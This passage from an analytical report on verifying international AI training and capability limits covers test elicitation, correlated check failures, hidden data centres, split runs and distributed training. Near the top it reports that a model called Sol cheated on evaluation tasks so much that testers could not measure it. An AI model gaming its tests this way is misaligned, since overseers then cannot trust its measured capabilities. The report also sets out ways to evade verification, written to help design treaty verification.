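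Sol's rank among other models also changes. The 11.3-hour figure puts it roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

Each of the three rules has a drawback. Counting cheating as failure gives a cautious estimate of useful skill, but it makes the limit more lenient the more a model cheats. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do, although breaking into a test environment is itself a skill that a capability limit might cover. Discarding the attempts can lose useful data. In Sol's case, it removed all the data for several informative long tasks, which were already scarce. The best response for a verifier is probably to repair the tasks and run them again. Better instructions may also help, since METR believes that the wording of the prompts and tasks affects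 how often a model cheats.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. That was a reasonable judgement for a voluntary evaluation, but OpenAI had supplied those scores, and a rival state would be unlikely to accept evidence from the party being inspected.

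### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgement

METR published new results on 20 November 2026. The post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), states in its full title that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take humans far longer than those in the original suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a human about a working week, and that the length of task models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

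To enforce a fixed limit, such as 16 hours, a verifier needs many tasks somewhat longer than the limit, but it does not need longer ones as the strongest models improve. It does have to keep paying people to write and time new tasks to replace those that have become public.

The open-ended tasks are harder to score. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. No program can check such work, so a limit that covers it would need human judges, and each side would want a say in choosing them. The proposed American ban on AI that surpasses human abilities across most fields would require tests of this sort.

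The mix of tasks in a test can also decide whether a model complies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the success rates of AI agents on the company's own research work: 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. On a test with equal shares of the three, the agents would score 46%. If only a tenth of the tasks were monitoring and the rest were split equally between the other two, they would score 35% (own arithmetic). The same agents would therefore exceed a limit of 40% on the first test but not on the second.

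Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks and, judging by OpenAI's internal data, greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. If he is right, a limit based on such benchmarks would catch models that are less capable in practice than their scores suggest, even if the verifier applied the limit correctly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats proving that a model scores below a certain value as a separate task from showing that this value addresses the danger.

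### Independent teams

A verifier can raise the chance of eliciting a capability by asking several teams to work on the same model. If the teams succeed or fail independently, the bound for independent checks applies, with q in place of d. If q is 0.5, the chance that five teams all fail is about 3% (own arithmetic). That chance would be higher for teams that learned their methods from the same papers and use the same scaffold.

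False alarms add up too. If five teams each have a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a compliant model, the chance that at least one of them does is 23%. The verifier can retest the highest-scoring set-up on new tasks. A retest with the same error rate would cut the false-alarm rate to about 1%, but it would also clear 5% of the true violators that the first round had caught (own arithmetic). The retest therefore has to be longer than the first test if the overall tolerance is 5%.

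The verifier could also estimate q by repeating elicitation. It could give a second team several models in which a first team has already demonstrated a capability, without revealing the first team's findings, and count how often the second team finds the capability too. This estimate would probably be too high, because a capability that one team has found is likely to be one of the easier ones to find.

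### Access to the model

For the Sol evaluation, OpenAI gave METR the final version of the model and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. METR could also read the model's unedited reasoning and received a guide to setting up OpenAI's own scaffold. This access should have helped METR elicit the model's capabilities, because a refusal can look like inability, and the reasoning may show whether a model failed because it lacked skill or because a tool broke.

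METR used both versions through an API, a connection to a model running on the developer's servers. Testers who had the weights could also train the model on examples of the task, run it for as long as they liked and keep their questions hidden from the developer. They could compute a hash of the weights and check that the developer later used the same model. METR does not estimate how much access to the weights would have changed Sol's result. Handing over the weights is a far greater disclosure risk for the developer than providing an API, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. Testing inside a neutral, jointly guarded data centre, as Harack proposes for the most sensitive work, might make that risk acceptable.

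Testers who have access to a model may still be unable to publish what they find. OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR says that the review did not change its conclusions, but that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. In November, METR published a report finding that AI development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence because it considered the data proprietary and useful to competitors. Outsiders therefore cannot check how METR reached its figure. A treaty would need to let the other parties' experts examine such evidence in confidence.

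Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, since developers keep changing their models and the software around them. They want findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. Under a capability limit, a better scaffold could invalidate even a well-supported pass without any change to the weights. The verifier would then have to elicit the model's capabilities and test them again, preferably with tasks the developer has not seen.

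## When checks fail together

Five teams that use the same scaffold can all fail to elicit the same capability, and fourteen inspectors who read the same falsified register can all overlook the same training run. The bound for independent checks does not account for such shared failures, because it multiplies each check's probability of a miss as if the misses were unrelated.

Suppose a verifier makes ten checks, each with a 0.3 chance of detecting a violation. If the checks are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.7^10, or 2.8%. Suppose instead that in a quarter of cases the violator has a trick that defeats every check, and that in the remaining cases each check independently has a 0.4 chance of detection. The average detection rate is still 0.3, but the chance that all ten miss is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.6^10, or 25%, and more checks cannot bring it below 25% (own arithmetic). Trials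 of single checks would show a detection rate of 0.3 in both situations, so the verifier could not use them to tell which situation it is in.

The general rule behind this is Jensen's inequality. When all the checks share a detection rate d that is uncertain,

average of (1 − d)^n ≥ (1 − average d)^n

The reason is that a drop in d raises the chance of a miss by more than an equal rise in d lowers it. With ten checks, the chance of a miss is 2.8% when d is 0.3, 0.6% when d is 0.4, and 10.7% when d is 0.2. If 0.2 and 0.4 are equally likely, the average miss rate is higher than 2.8% (own arithmetic). This increase occurs because all the checks share the same uncertain d. If d varied independently for each check, the original bound would hold with the average d.

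In the running example, suppose that d is the same for every check and equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, averaging 0.2. Fourteen checks then miss the violation 12% of the time instead of 4.4%, and the verifier needs 22 checks to meet the 5% tolerance. A clean record is also less reassuring when checks can fail together. If a verifier starts out 50% sure of a violation and runs ten checks that each have a 0.3 chance of detecting it, ten clean results lower that to 2.7% if the checks are independent, but only to 20% if there is a one-in-four chance that a trick defeats them all (own arithmetic).

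### A floor that more checks cannot lower

Engineers call a single cause that disables several safeguards a common-cause failure. Let c be the probability that such a cause defeats every check, and let d be the detection rate when it does not. The chance of missing a violation is then

c + (1 − c)(1 − d)^n

*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, describes a common cause the same way for two protective barriers. When each barrier is reliable on its own, even a small c can account for most of the remaining risk. The table shows the effect of c on the running example (own arithmetic).

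| Chance that a shared weakness defeats every check | Checks needed for β = 5% at d = 0.2 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 14 |
| 1% | 15 |
| 2% | 16 |
| 3% | 18 |
| 4% | 21 |
| 5% | No number is enough |

A verifier could easily overlook a weakness of this size. At c = 5%, it causes only about 6% of any single check's misses (own arithmetic). Reliability engineers call this share the beta factor, which is unrelated to the tolerance β. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* applies the beta factor to AI auditors that share a model, training data or tools with the system they audit. By the rule of three, a verifier would have to plant about 60 varied violations and catch every one to be 95% confident that c is below 5%. Even then, a violator might think of a method that the verifier did not test.

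Some shared weaknesses delay detection without preventing it. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) distinguishes two cases for automated monitors of financial markets. If a violation leaves no trace in what the monitors measure, adding monitors doesn't help. If it does leave a trace but the same background noise disturbs every monitor, adding monitors helps only up to a point, though repeated observation still reveals the violation eventually. Power meters on a data centre could face either problem. A battery might remove the rhythm of training from every meter's readings, or other machinery might only obscure it.

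Verifiers may want AI to read job records and logs, but AI reviewers often make the same mistakes. In *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026), two AI agents triaged 82,332 cases, and each was wrong about 20% of the time. Both were wrong in 13.4% of cases, compared with the 3.8% expected if their errors were independent. The agents agreed in 91% of the cases whose danger the system underrated, so sending only their disagreements to a human would have missed most of those cases. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulated panels of three AI reviewers, in which a panel fails if at least two reviewers fail. Giving all three the same faulty observation raised the panel's failure rate from 0.4% to 99.6%.

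Two methods that look different can still share an input. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes two programs that were meant to check each other's results from a catalogue of satellites. Both imported the same table of status codes, so no error in the table could make them disagree. Somebody found the errors by going back to the catalogue's own definitions. A verifier of a training limit could have the same problem if its replays and power measurements both started from the developer's list of chips.

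### Why independent inspectors miss the same things

Inspectors can fail together even if they never communicate and share no equipment, because some violations are hard for everyone to find. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved the equivalent result for computer programs in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. Engineers had hoped to make software safer by having several teams write the same program separately and taking a vote among their outputs, on the assumption that the programs would fail independently.

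Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen team's program fails on a particular input. Two programs both fail on that input with probability θ^2. Averaged over all inputs, this gives

P(both fail) = (average θ)^2 + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Otherwise, the programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If the two conditions are equally common, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%.

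The excess can be much larger when failures are rare. In an example with assumed figures, a single program fails on one input in 5,000, and the designers want the voting system to fail on fewer than one in a billion. The independence formula gives five programs, but the system needs 17.

For a verifier, θ is the chance that one check misses a particular kind of violation. A verifier needs only one check to succeed, so more checks of the same kind will eventually expose any violation they have some chance of finding. This is an advantage over a voting system, where if most programs fail on an input, they outvote the correct minority, however many programs there are.

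### Adding a different kind of check

*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the theory to teams that use different methods. A problem that is hard for one method may be easy for another, so two programs can in theory fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied this to the search for faults, which is closer to a verifier's task. They used data from an experiment with two simulated railway signalling programs, each containing eight planted faults. Twenty-seven students looked for the faults by reading the code and 36 by testing the programs. Readers missed 43% of the faults on average and testers 48%. The table shows the share that two people would both miss.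 The first two figures for independent checks are this report's own calculations.

| Two checks | Share missed if independent | Share missed according to the data |
|---|---|---|
| Two readers | 18.1% | 24.4% |
| Two testers | 23.3% | 30.6% |
| One reader and one tester | 20.6% | 18.9% |

Combining the methods worked better because readers and testers tended to miss different faults. One fault was missed by 15% of readers and 94% of testers, and another by 81% of readers and 28% of testers. The advantage grows with more people. Based on the same data, four readers would miss 11% of the faults and four testers 18%, but two of each would miss 5% (own arithmetic).

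Littlewood and colleagues prove that if several kinds of check are equally effective, it is best to use all of them and spread the effort as evenly as possible. But when one kind is much better at finding the likely faults, using it twice can be more effective than using it once alongside a weaker kind.

*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* recommends building two safeguards on different physical quantities, technologies, signal paths or power sources so that they are less likely to fail together. For a training limit, this favours combining replays with power meters and interviews over tripling the number of replays. A battery that hides training from a power meter wouldn't help a false job record pass a replay. Training all the inspectors together might make each of them better but also more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off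 for programs, which can become more reliable but less diverse as developers remove faults.

Wasil and colleagues make a similar case for combining ten methods of verification, including satellite images, customs data and inspections. They compare the methods to slices of Swiss cheese, in which each slice covers the holes in the others. They also describe ways to evade individual methods, some of which would probably weaken more than one. For example, putting a data centre inside a power plant would hide its electricity use and make its heat look less suspicious on an infrared image.

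### The six layers

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* contains the most detailed proposal for combining checks on AI. It is a working paper, without formal peer review, by Mauricio Baker of RAND, an American research organisation, and his colleagues. They propose six layers of checks, which they call "largely independent". Each full layer would have to verify that declared work is described truthfully, that it obeys the rules, that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centres.

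| Layer | How it would reveal a violation | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep a signed record of their work | Owners and suppliers cannot defeat the features unnoticed |
| Network taps | Devices compare traffic between chips with the declared work | Taps see enough traffic and can read it |
| Analog sensors, with replays | Power use and other readings show work that the declarations do not explain | Accurate estimates of what the declared work needs |
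| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report a violation | Somebody who knows is willing and able to speak |
| Interviews | Staff contradict each other or give the violation away | Accomplices cannot lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Agencies find evidence through spies, hacking or intercepted messages | The violator's secrecy is imperfect |

A violator that uses a few loyal, closely watched people weakens all of the last three layers. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, but they warn that the number of people needed could fall as AI automates more of the work.

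The technical layers also overlap because they all need secure hardware and software and share many security problems. If a verifier replays work on the same type of chip as the developer, as ReplayAudit requires, a backdoor in that chip could give the verifier false results and might also defeat the chip's own security features. One remedy is to make the developer convert its code to run on the verifier's hardware. Network taps that capture only part of the traffic may serve mainly to support replays, in which case they hardly count as a separate layer. Even with chips that block forbidden work, verifiers would still need to search for older chips without this feature.

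Some layers reinforce each other, however, and this kind of dependence helps a verifier. Defeating a security feature takes specialists to find the flaw and technicians to tamper with the chips, and each is a potential whistleblower. One expert told Baker and colleagues that the United States has only 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, even counting graduate students. An attack on the technical layers can therefore make the other layers more likely to succeed.

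Overlap between layers can greatly increase the chance that all of them miss a violation. If each of the six layers had a 40% chance of revealing a violation and they were fully independent, all six would miss it 4.7% of the time, just within the tolerance. If the three layers that depend on people always succeeded or failed together, the miss rate would be 13%. If the three technical layers also succeeded or failed as a group, it would be 36% (own arithmetic). Nobody has measured the real figures. Since Baker and colleagues think states could probably get around the technical layers for now, a verifier starting today would depend mostly on the three layers that rely on people, which a small, loyal team can weaken together. Scher and Thiergart suggest that physical inspections can often replace technical methods that do not work yet.

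### The weakest route

The theory of coincident failure averages over faults that arise by accident, but a violator chooses how to cheat. In the example with ten checks, the trick worked in a quarter of cases. If every violator learned of it, the miss rate would rise from 25% to 100%.

In the railway data, a saboteur who could plant whichever of the 16 faults was hardest to find would get past two readers 66% of the time and two testers 89%. Against one reader and one tester, the best fault to plant would succeed 41% of the time (own arithmetic). Using different kinds of check therefore helps even more against a deliberate opponent than against accidents.

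A verification regime is only about as likely to detect a violation as the checks on its weakest route are, so a verifier with a fixed number of checks should distribute them to make every route equally risky for a violator.

The developer in the earlier example can hide a forbidden run behind false job records or on chips declared idle. Suppose now the detection rate is 0.2 for each check of the records and 0.1 for each check of the idle chips, and the verifier can make 30 checks in total. The table assumes that checks are independent and that the violator knows how the verifier divides them (own arithmetic).

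| Checks of records | Checks of idle chips | Chance of missing false records | Chance of missing use of idle chips | D against the violator's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 0.1% | 100% | 0% |
| 20 | 10 | 1.2% | 35% | 65% |
| 15 | 15 | 3.5% | 21% | 79% |
| 10 | 20 | 10.7% | 12.2% | 88% |
| 5 | 25 | 33% | 7% | 67% |

The best division puts two thirds of the checks on the route where each check is less effective. Keeping the miss rate to 5% on both routes would take 43 checks, 14 of the records and 29 of the idle chips. A hidden data centre would be a third route, which neither kind of check covers.

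Choosing one route at random does not help either. If the verifier tosses a coin and uses all 30 checks on either the records or the idle chips, a violator on either route escapes at least half the time. Jensen's inequality applies again, because adding checks to a route raises the chance of detection by less than removing them lowers it.

The weakest-route rule is an approximation. A violator may choose a riskier route because it costs less, as Baker and colleagues note, or may combine routes. If it does half of the forbidden work on each of two routes, and this halves the detection rate of every check, its chance of escape under the best division in the table rises only from 12.2% to 12.5% (own arithmetic). The violator gains much more if the verifier ignores small discrepancies, because two violations that are each too small to raise an alarm can add up to a forbidden run. Baker and colleagues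 suggest lowering the threshold on each route, for example to half of the overall limit when there are two routes.

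## Leakage outside the reach of the checks

A developer who trains a forbidden model in an undeclared data centre avoids every check of declared chips and records. The leakage λ is the probability that a violation is out of reach in this way. Let D_u be the probability that the verifier finds such a violation by other means, such as satellite images, intelligence or a whistleblower. The probability of missing a violation is then

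λ(1 − D_u) + (1 − λ)(1 − d)^n

The part before the plus sign is the chance that the violation is out of reach and nobody finds it. The part after it is the chance that the violation is within reach and all n checks miss it. Extra checks reduce only the part after the plus sign, so if λ(1 − D_u) exceeds the tolerance β, no number of ordinary checks is enough. Otherwise the verifier needs

n ≥ ln[(β − λ(1 − D_u)) / (1 − λ)] / ln(1 − d)

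In the running example, 4% leakage that the verifier cannot detect raises the number of checks needed from 14 to 21. A shared weakness that defeats every check 4% of the time has the same effect. The verifier can offset leakage by raising D_u, as the table shows for β = 5% and d = 0.2 (own arithmetic).

| Leakage λ | D_u = 0 | D_u = 25% | D_u = 50% | D_u = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
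| 4% | 21 | 18 | 16 | 15 |
| 6% | No number is enough | 24 | 18 | 15 |
| 10% | No number is enough | No number is enough | No number is enough | 16 |

When leakage (λ) is greater than the tolerance (β), D_u has to exceed 1 − β/λ. With a tolerance of 5%, D_u has to be more than 50% for a leakage of 10%, and more than 90% for a leakage of 50%. If D_u reaches 95%, 14 checks are enough at any level of leakage (own arithmetic).

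### Why leakage is not a constant

The formula uses a fixed λ, but λ depends on where the violator chooses to train. Suppose that D_u is 25% and the violator knows it. If the verifier makes one check of declared sites, it has a 20% chance of discovering a violation there, so the violator stays. A second check raises that chance to 36%, so the violator does better to move to a hidden site. The third and later checks at declared sites don't raise the chance of catching this violator (own arithmetic). λ is then 100%, and the detection probability of the whole regime is D_u, as the weakest-route rule implies.

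A verifier therefore can't safely estimate λ from past violations. If most past violators used declared chips, they may have done so because few inspectors looked at those chips, and stricter inspections could drive the next violator away from declared chips.

The ordinary checks are still worth making because, without them, a violator could use its largest data centre, with all its staff and power, and would have no reason to build a smaller one in secret. Some parties can also move training beyond the reach of the checks more easily than others. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing power they use and get most of it from cloud companies. Either would need a supplier's help or a secret purchase to train out of sight. A state with its own chips and power stations has more options, so a treaty between rival states should probably assume a λ close to 100%.

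### Chips and sites that nobody has declared

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three problems: stopping monitored facilities from breaking the rule, bringing newly made chips into monitored facilities, and finding existing chips that are hidden. They compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that the proposals focus mostly on facilities that are already monitored.

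They expect monitoring of known facilities to remain possible even if a violation needs few chips, because inspectors can watch each chip separately and, in the worst case, cut the power to a whole site. They are also optimistic about monitoring new chips, because only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Hidden chips are harder to find when a violation needs few of them, because a smaller site leaves fewer traces and could be in more buildings.

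If the regime controlled every new chip, the verifier would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. Export controls have fallen far short of controlling every new chip. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents (90% confidence interval 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, or about 3% of the world's stock. A treaty that tracked each chip from the factory to the data centre should leak less, although no such treaty has been tried.

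The existing stock of chips is also poorly documented. Of the 20.2 million chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's count, 4.5 million have no named owner. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million of these to China as a whole and 3.36 million to "other" owners. Most of the chips in the "other" group are probably not hidden, since Epoch AI lists smaller cloud companies, state-backed projects, firms that run their own models and scientific laboratories among the owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of them and leave about a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

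That bound is only as accurate as the chip count behind it. In April 2026, Epoch AI discovered that it had overstated the "other" category by about 1 million H100-equivalents because it had not subtracted chips owned by Oracle. This single error was as large as the whole quantity that Koopmanschap and Barten consider unaccounted for. The count cannot replace a register because it comes from company earnings, analysts' estimates and press reports.

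Physical searches work well for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten report that a classifier for identifying data centres found all those above 10 MW in its sample, but missed all four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. They conclude that sites of about 10 MW, the power drawn by a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, are mostly detectable if the owner doesn't try to hide them, and that smaller sites are much harder to detect.

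Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that an owner could hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They acknowledge that the evidence for these figures is thin. The 10,000 figure comes from one analysis of public information, intelligence agencies may do better, and the effect of deliberate concealment is largely unstudied.

The paper therefore gives no value for D_u. The closest figure is an assumption in Epoch AI's smuggling estimate. To estimate the total from known cases, Epoch AI had to guess the share of diverted chips that had been detected. It chose a median of 25% and a 90% range of 10% to 80%, influenced by detection rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. With a D_u of 25%, ordinary checks can meet a 5% tolerance only if λ is below 6.7%. The limit on λ is 5.6% at a D_u of 10%, and 25% at a D_u of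 80% (own arithmetic).

These percentages may overstate how well a verifier would do. They include diversions discovered long after the chips had left, and learning that chips are missing does not reveal where they are. In one case that Epoch AI cites from press reports, a cloud provider had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 in the provider's data centres. A verifier who discovered this gap would still have to find about 50,000 chips.

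Several sources of evidence can raise D_u. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests asking the suppliers of other specialised equipment for their records, because a data centre needs much more than chips. Mismatches in trade statistics can also help. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If each source had a 30% chance of exposing a hidden site and the sources were independent, the verifier would need nine of them to reach a D_u of 95% (own arithmetic), and there may not be that many.

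### How much training a hidden site could do

Ten thousand H100s running at 40% of their rated speed perform about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year (own arithmetic). A site of this size, which Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out, could therefore exceed the compute threshold in the Californian and New York laws within ten months. The table shows how large a hidden site would have to be to exceed other limits at the same efficiency (own arithmetic).

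| Training limit H (FLOP) | H100s that reach it in a year | Time that 10,000 H100s would need |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 79 | 3 days |
| 10^25 | 790 | 29 days |
| 10^26 | 7,900 | 9.5 months |
| 10^27 | 79,000 | 8 years |

Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared specify a cap on training compute. Two set it at 10^27 FLOP, one at 10^25 and one, the draft by Scher and colleagues, at 10^24. To exceed a cap of 10^27 FLOP quickly, a violator would need a site so large that it would be difficult to hide. A site drawing less than 100 kW would be enough to exceed a cap of 10^24 FLOP, and Koopmanschap and Barten point out that millions of ordinary commercial customers use that much electricity.

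Visiting every candidate is feasible only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. If one of 30,000 known data centres contained the forbidden run, inspectors would have to visit 28,500 of them at random to have a 95% chance of reaching it (own arithmetic), and these visits would miss a run at a hidden site.

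A stricter cap is thus harder to enforce against hidden sites, but it leaves more room for error, because a run slightly above 10^24 FLOP produces a model weaker than some that anyone can already download. Negotiators could accept a low D_u for runs slightly over the cap and require a high D_u for runs ten or a hundred times over it, which need correspondingly larger sites.

### Runs split among accounts or providers

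A developer can also stay within declared data centres and split a training run into parts that each look small. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) compares this to splitting a bank transfer to keep each payment below the amount a bank must report. The parts can run in sequence, each starting from the weights the last one produced, or at the same time while exchanging updates.

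Seferis and Fist's method relies on records that cloud companies mostly keep already. It classifies each job by its total computation, its speed, and the bandwidth between its machines. A job is labeled "training" if all three exceed their thresholds and "potentially training" if only one or two do. To enforce a limit of 10^26 FLOP, they suggest a computation threshold of 10^24 FLOP per job, which catches a run split into as many as a hundred equal parts.

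The method then adds up each customer's suspicious jobs. It combines jobs that ran in sequence, and jobs that ran in parallel if they exchanged more than a set amount of data. If the total computation or combined speed exceeds a threshold, an inspector examines the jobs more closely. Anyone who stays below the speed threshold would need at least three or four years to train a frontier model, and Seferis and Fist expect the model to be out of date by then.

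Seferis and Fist find one case in which the method fails. If the parts of a run could train while exchanging hardly any data, the records would contain nothing to connect them. Developers might, for example, train separate "experts" and combine them at the end. Seferis and Fist note that nobody had shown this to work at the frontier.

The argument is convincing for a customer who uses its own name, but it also depends heavily on other assumptions. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can host frontier training, that each knows who its customers are, and that they share reports with each other or a regulator. A run split across providers needs only part of its computing power from each, so smaller companies matter too, and Epoch AI counts dozens of them. The method also covers only rented chips. The government in Shavit's example, which borrows a tenth of the chips from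 each of ten companies, would escape it if those companies did not report.

Seferis and Fist did not test their method on real jobs, so their paper gives neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate. They accept more false alarms to avoid missing a run. A verifier would have to plant split runs and count how many the cloud companies reported before assuming that the ordinary checks can detect them.

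### Distributed training and limits on links between chips

In ordinary training, chips that hold copies of the same model exchange updates after every step, which requires very fast connections. Serving users requires far less traffic between copies, because each copy can answer a request on its own. A verifier could therefore cap the speed of the links between groups of chips, so that the groups can serve users but not train a large model together.

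Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, built a small test setup with four Nvidia A100 chips in two machines. The machines exchanged an average of 1 to 3 GB a second during training and about 10 kB a second while answering text requests. Image generation came closest to the proposed limit of 1 MB a second, peaking at about 700 kB a second.

Distributed training narrows this gap. The best-known method, DiLoCo, lets each group of chips train alone for many steps before the groups combine their results. When Sarbakysh and Moskvin had the two machines combine results only every 500 steps, total traffic fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. The monitor still raised an alarm, because each exchange caused a burst of 150 to 200 MB a second.

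A hard cap of 1 MB a second would slow a DiLoCo run much less than an ordinary run. At that rate, the ordinary run's 10 TB would take about 116 days to move, and the DiLoCo run's 100 GB about 28 hours. The ordinary run would have needed less than two hours for its traffic at full speed, so the cap would slow it roughly 2,000-fold. It would slow the DiLoCo run only about 20-fold, if the computing time is the same (own arithmetic). A verifier who relied on the cap alone would get much less protection than one who also used an alarm and investigated the bursts.

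Sarbakysh and Moskvin list serious limitations. The inspected party controls the machines running their monitoring software and could easily make it report false figures. Small training runs can fit inside one group of chips, where the limit does not apply. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, consists largely of work that the limit permits, and LoRA also needs less traffic. Tests on four chips and small models cannot show how a production cluster would behave.

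Distributed training has moved beyond the models of up to a billion parameters that Seferis and Fist had in mind. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a later version of DiLoCo trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States, connected at 2 to 5 gigabits a second. The training needed 236 times less bandwidth than the conventional method, and the model did as well on standard tests as one trained in a single data centre. Twelve billion parameters is still small for a frontier model, but the result weakens any arguments that depend on distributed training not scaling.

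The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues requires registration of any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents, and counts machines as one cluster if the links between them are faster than 25 gigabits a second or if they work together on a job. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges that this left a loophole. A distributed run was already illegal, but an inspector who found one small, slowly connected group of chips would have had no proof that it belonged to anything larger.

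As a remedy, MIRI proposes requiring registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Based on a simulation, it estimates that this would nearly double the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and require five times as many sites. The violator would need tens of thousands of sites, and technicians would have to visit each one, so MIRI considers it highly unlikely that all would stay secret.

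That reasoning holds for a frontier model but not for the draft's cap. Five unregistered groups of 16 H100s could together perform 10^24 FLOP in a year if they could split the work without losing efficiency (own arithmetic). Few people would need to know about the five sites. As with hidden data centres, the verifier has a good chance of detecting large violations but a poor chance of detecting small ones.

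*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) rates chip tracking, whistleblower programmes and limits on unregistered hardware among the most effective countermeasures, but says that bandwidth caps on AI sites would probably fail against a determined developer. This is compatible with Sarbakysh and Moskvin's results, because they tested a much tighter limit between machines that the verifier already knew about. Link limits may raise the detection rate at declared sites, but they do not raise D_u. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training continues to scale, large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade.

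### When the same capability needs less computation

*The Closing Window* (2026) gives two conditions for a training limit to work. Advanced models must require large, monitored clusters, and any model a developer can train below the limit must be harmless. Better training methods threaten both conditions. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold a year.

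This makes violations harder to detect only if the verifier lowers H each year to keep the same capabilities out of reach, because it then has to find ever smaller sites. Chips also become more efficient. Scher and Thiergart estimate that performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year, so the power needed for a given capability would fall almost fivefold.

The table applies both rates to a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today and is trained by a violator over a year at a hidden site. The calculation (own arithmetic) starts from 1 kW per H100.

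| Years from now | H100-equivalents needed | Power draw |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,900 | 7.9 MW |
| 1 | 2,600 | 1.6 MW |
| 2 | 880 | 0.34 MW |
| 3 | 290 | 0.07 MW |

The site starts close to the size that public detection methods can mostly find, and its power falls to less than a hundredth of the starting level within three years. The decline could be slower for a covert developer, who may not learn of the newest training methods. Restrictions on research, such as those in the draft by Scher and colleagues, might also slow it, but Koopmanschap and Barten point out that nobody has calculated by how much.

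Cheaper training also increases the number of parties that could break the rule. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models actors who weigh the value of an AI capability against the cost of acquiring it. As the cost falls, more actors find the capability worth acquiring, so controls can weaken even when the policy stays the same. Export controls and cloud rules raise the cost again, which delays the spread of the capability but does not contain it permanently. Sytsma recommends enforcement whose cost grows slowly with the number of actors. Ordinary inspections do not qualify because the number of checks needed to catch every violator grows faster than the number of parties.

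A limit on computation may already miss some dangers. *Small models, big threats* (2026) finds that several harmful uses of models with fewer than 30 billion parameters need about as much computation as ordinary academic and commercial work, so a verifier cannot treat every job of that size as suspicious. Sytsma suggests using the time gained from controls to guard the other things a violator needs to turn a capability into harm, since these may stay scarce for longer.

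### Advance warning

Even a check within reach of the violation can fail if the inspected party knows it is coming. If the violator foresees each check independently with probability k, and a foreseen check never reveals anything, the detection rate falls from d to d(1 − k). For the running example, the requirement changes as follows (own arithmetic).

| Share of checks foreseen (k) | Detection rate per check | Checks needed for β = 5% |
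|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 14 |
| 25% | 0.15 | 19 |
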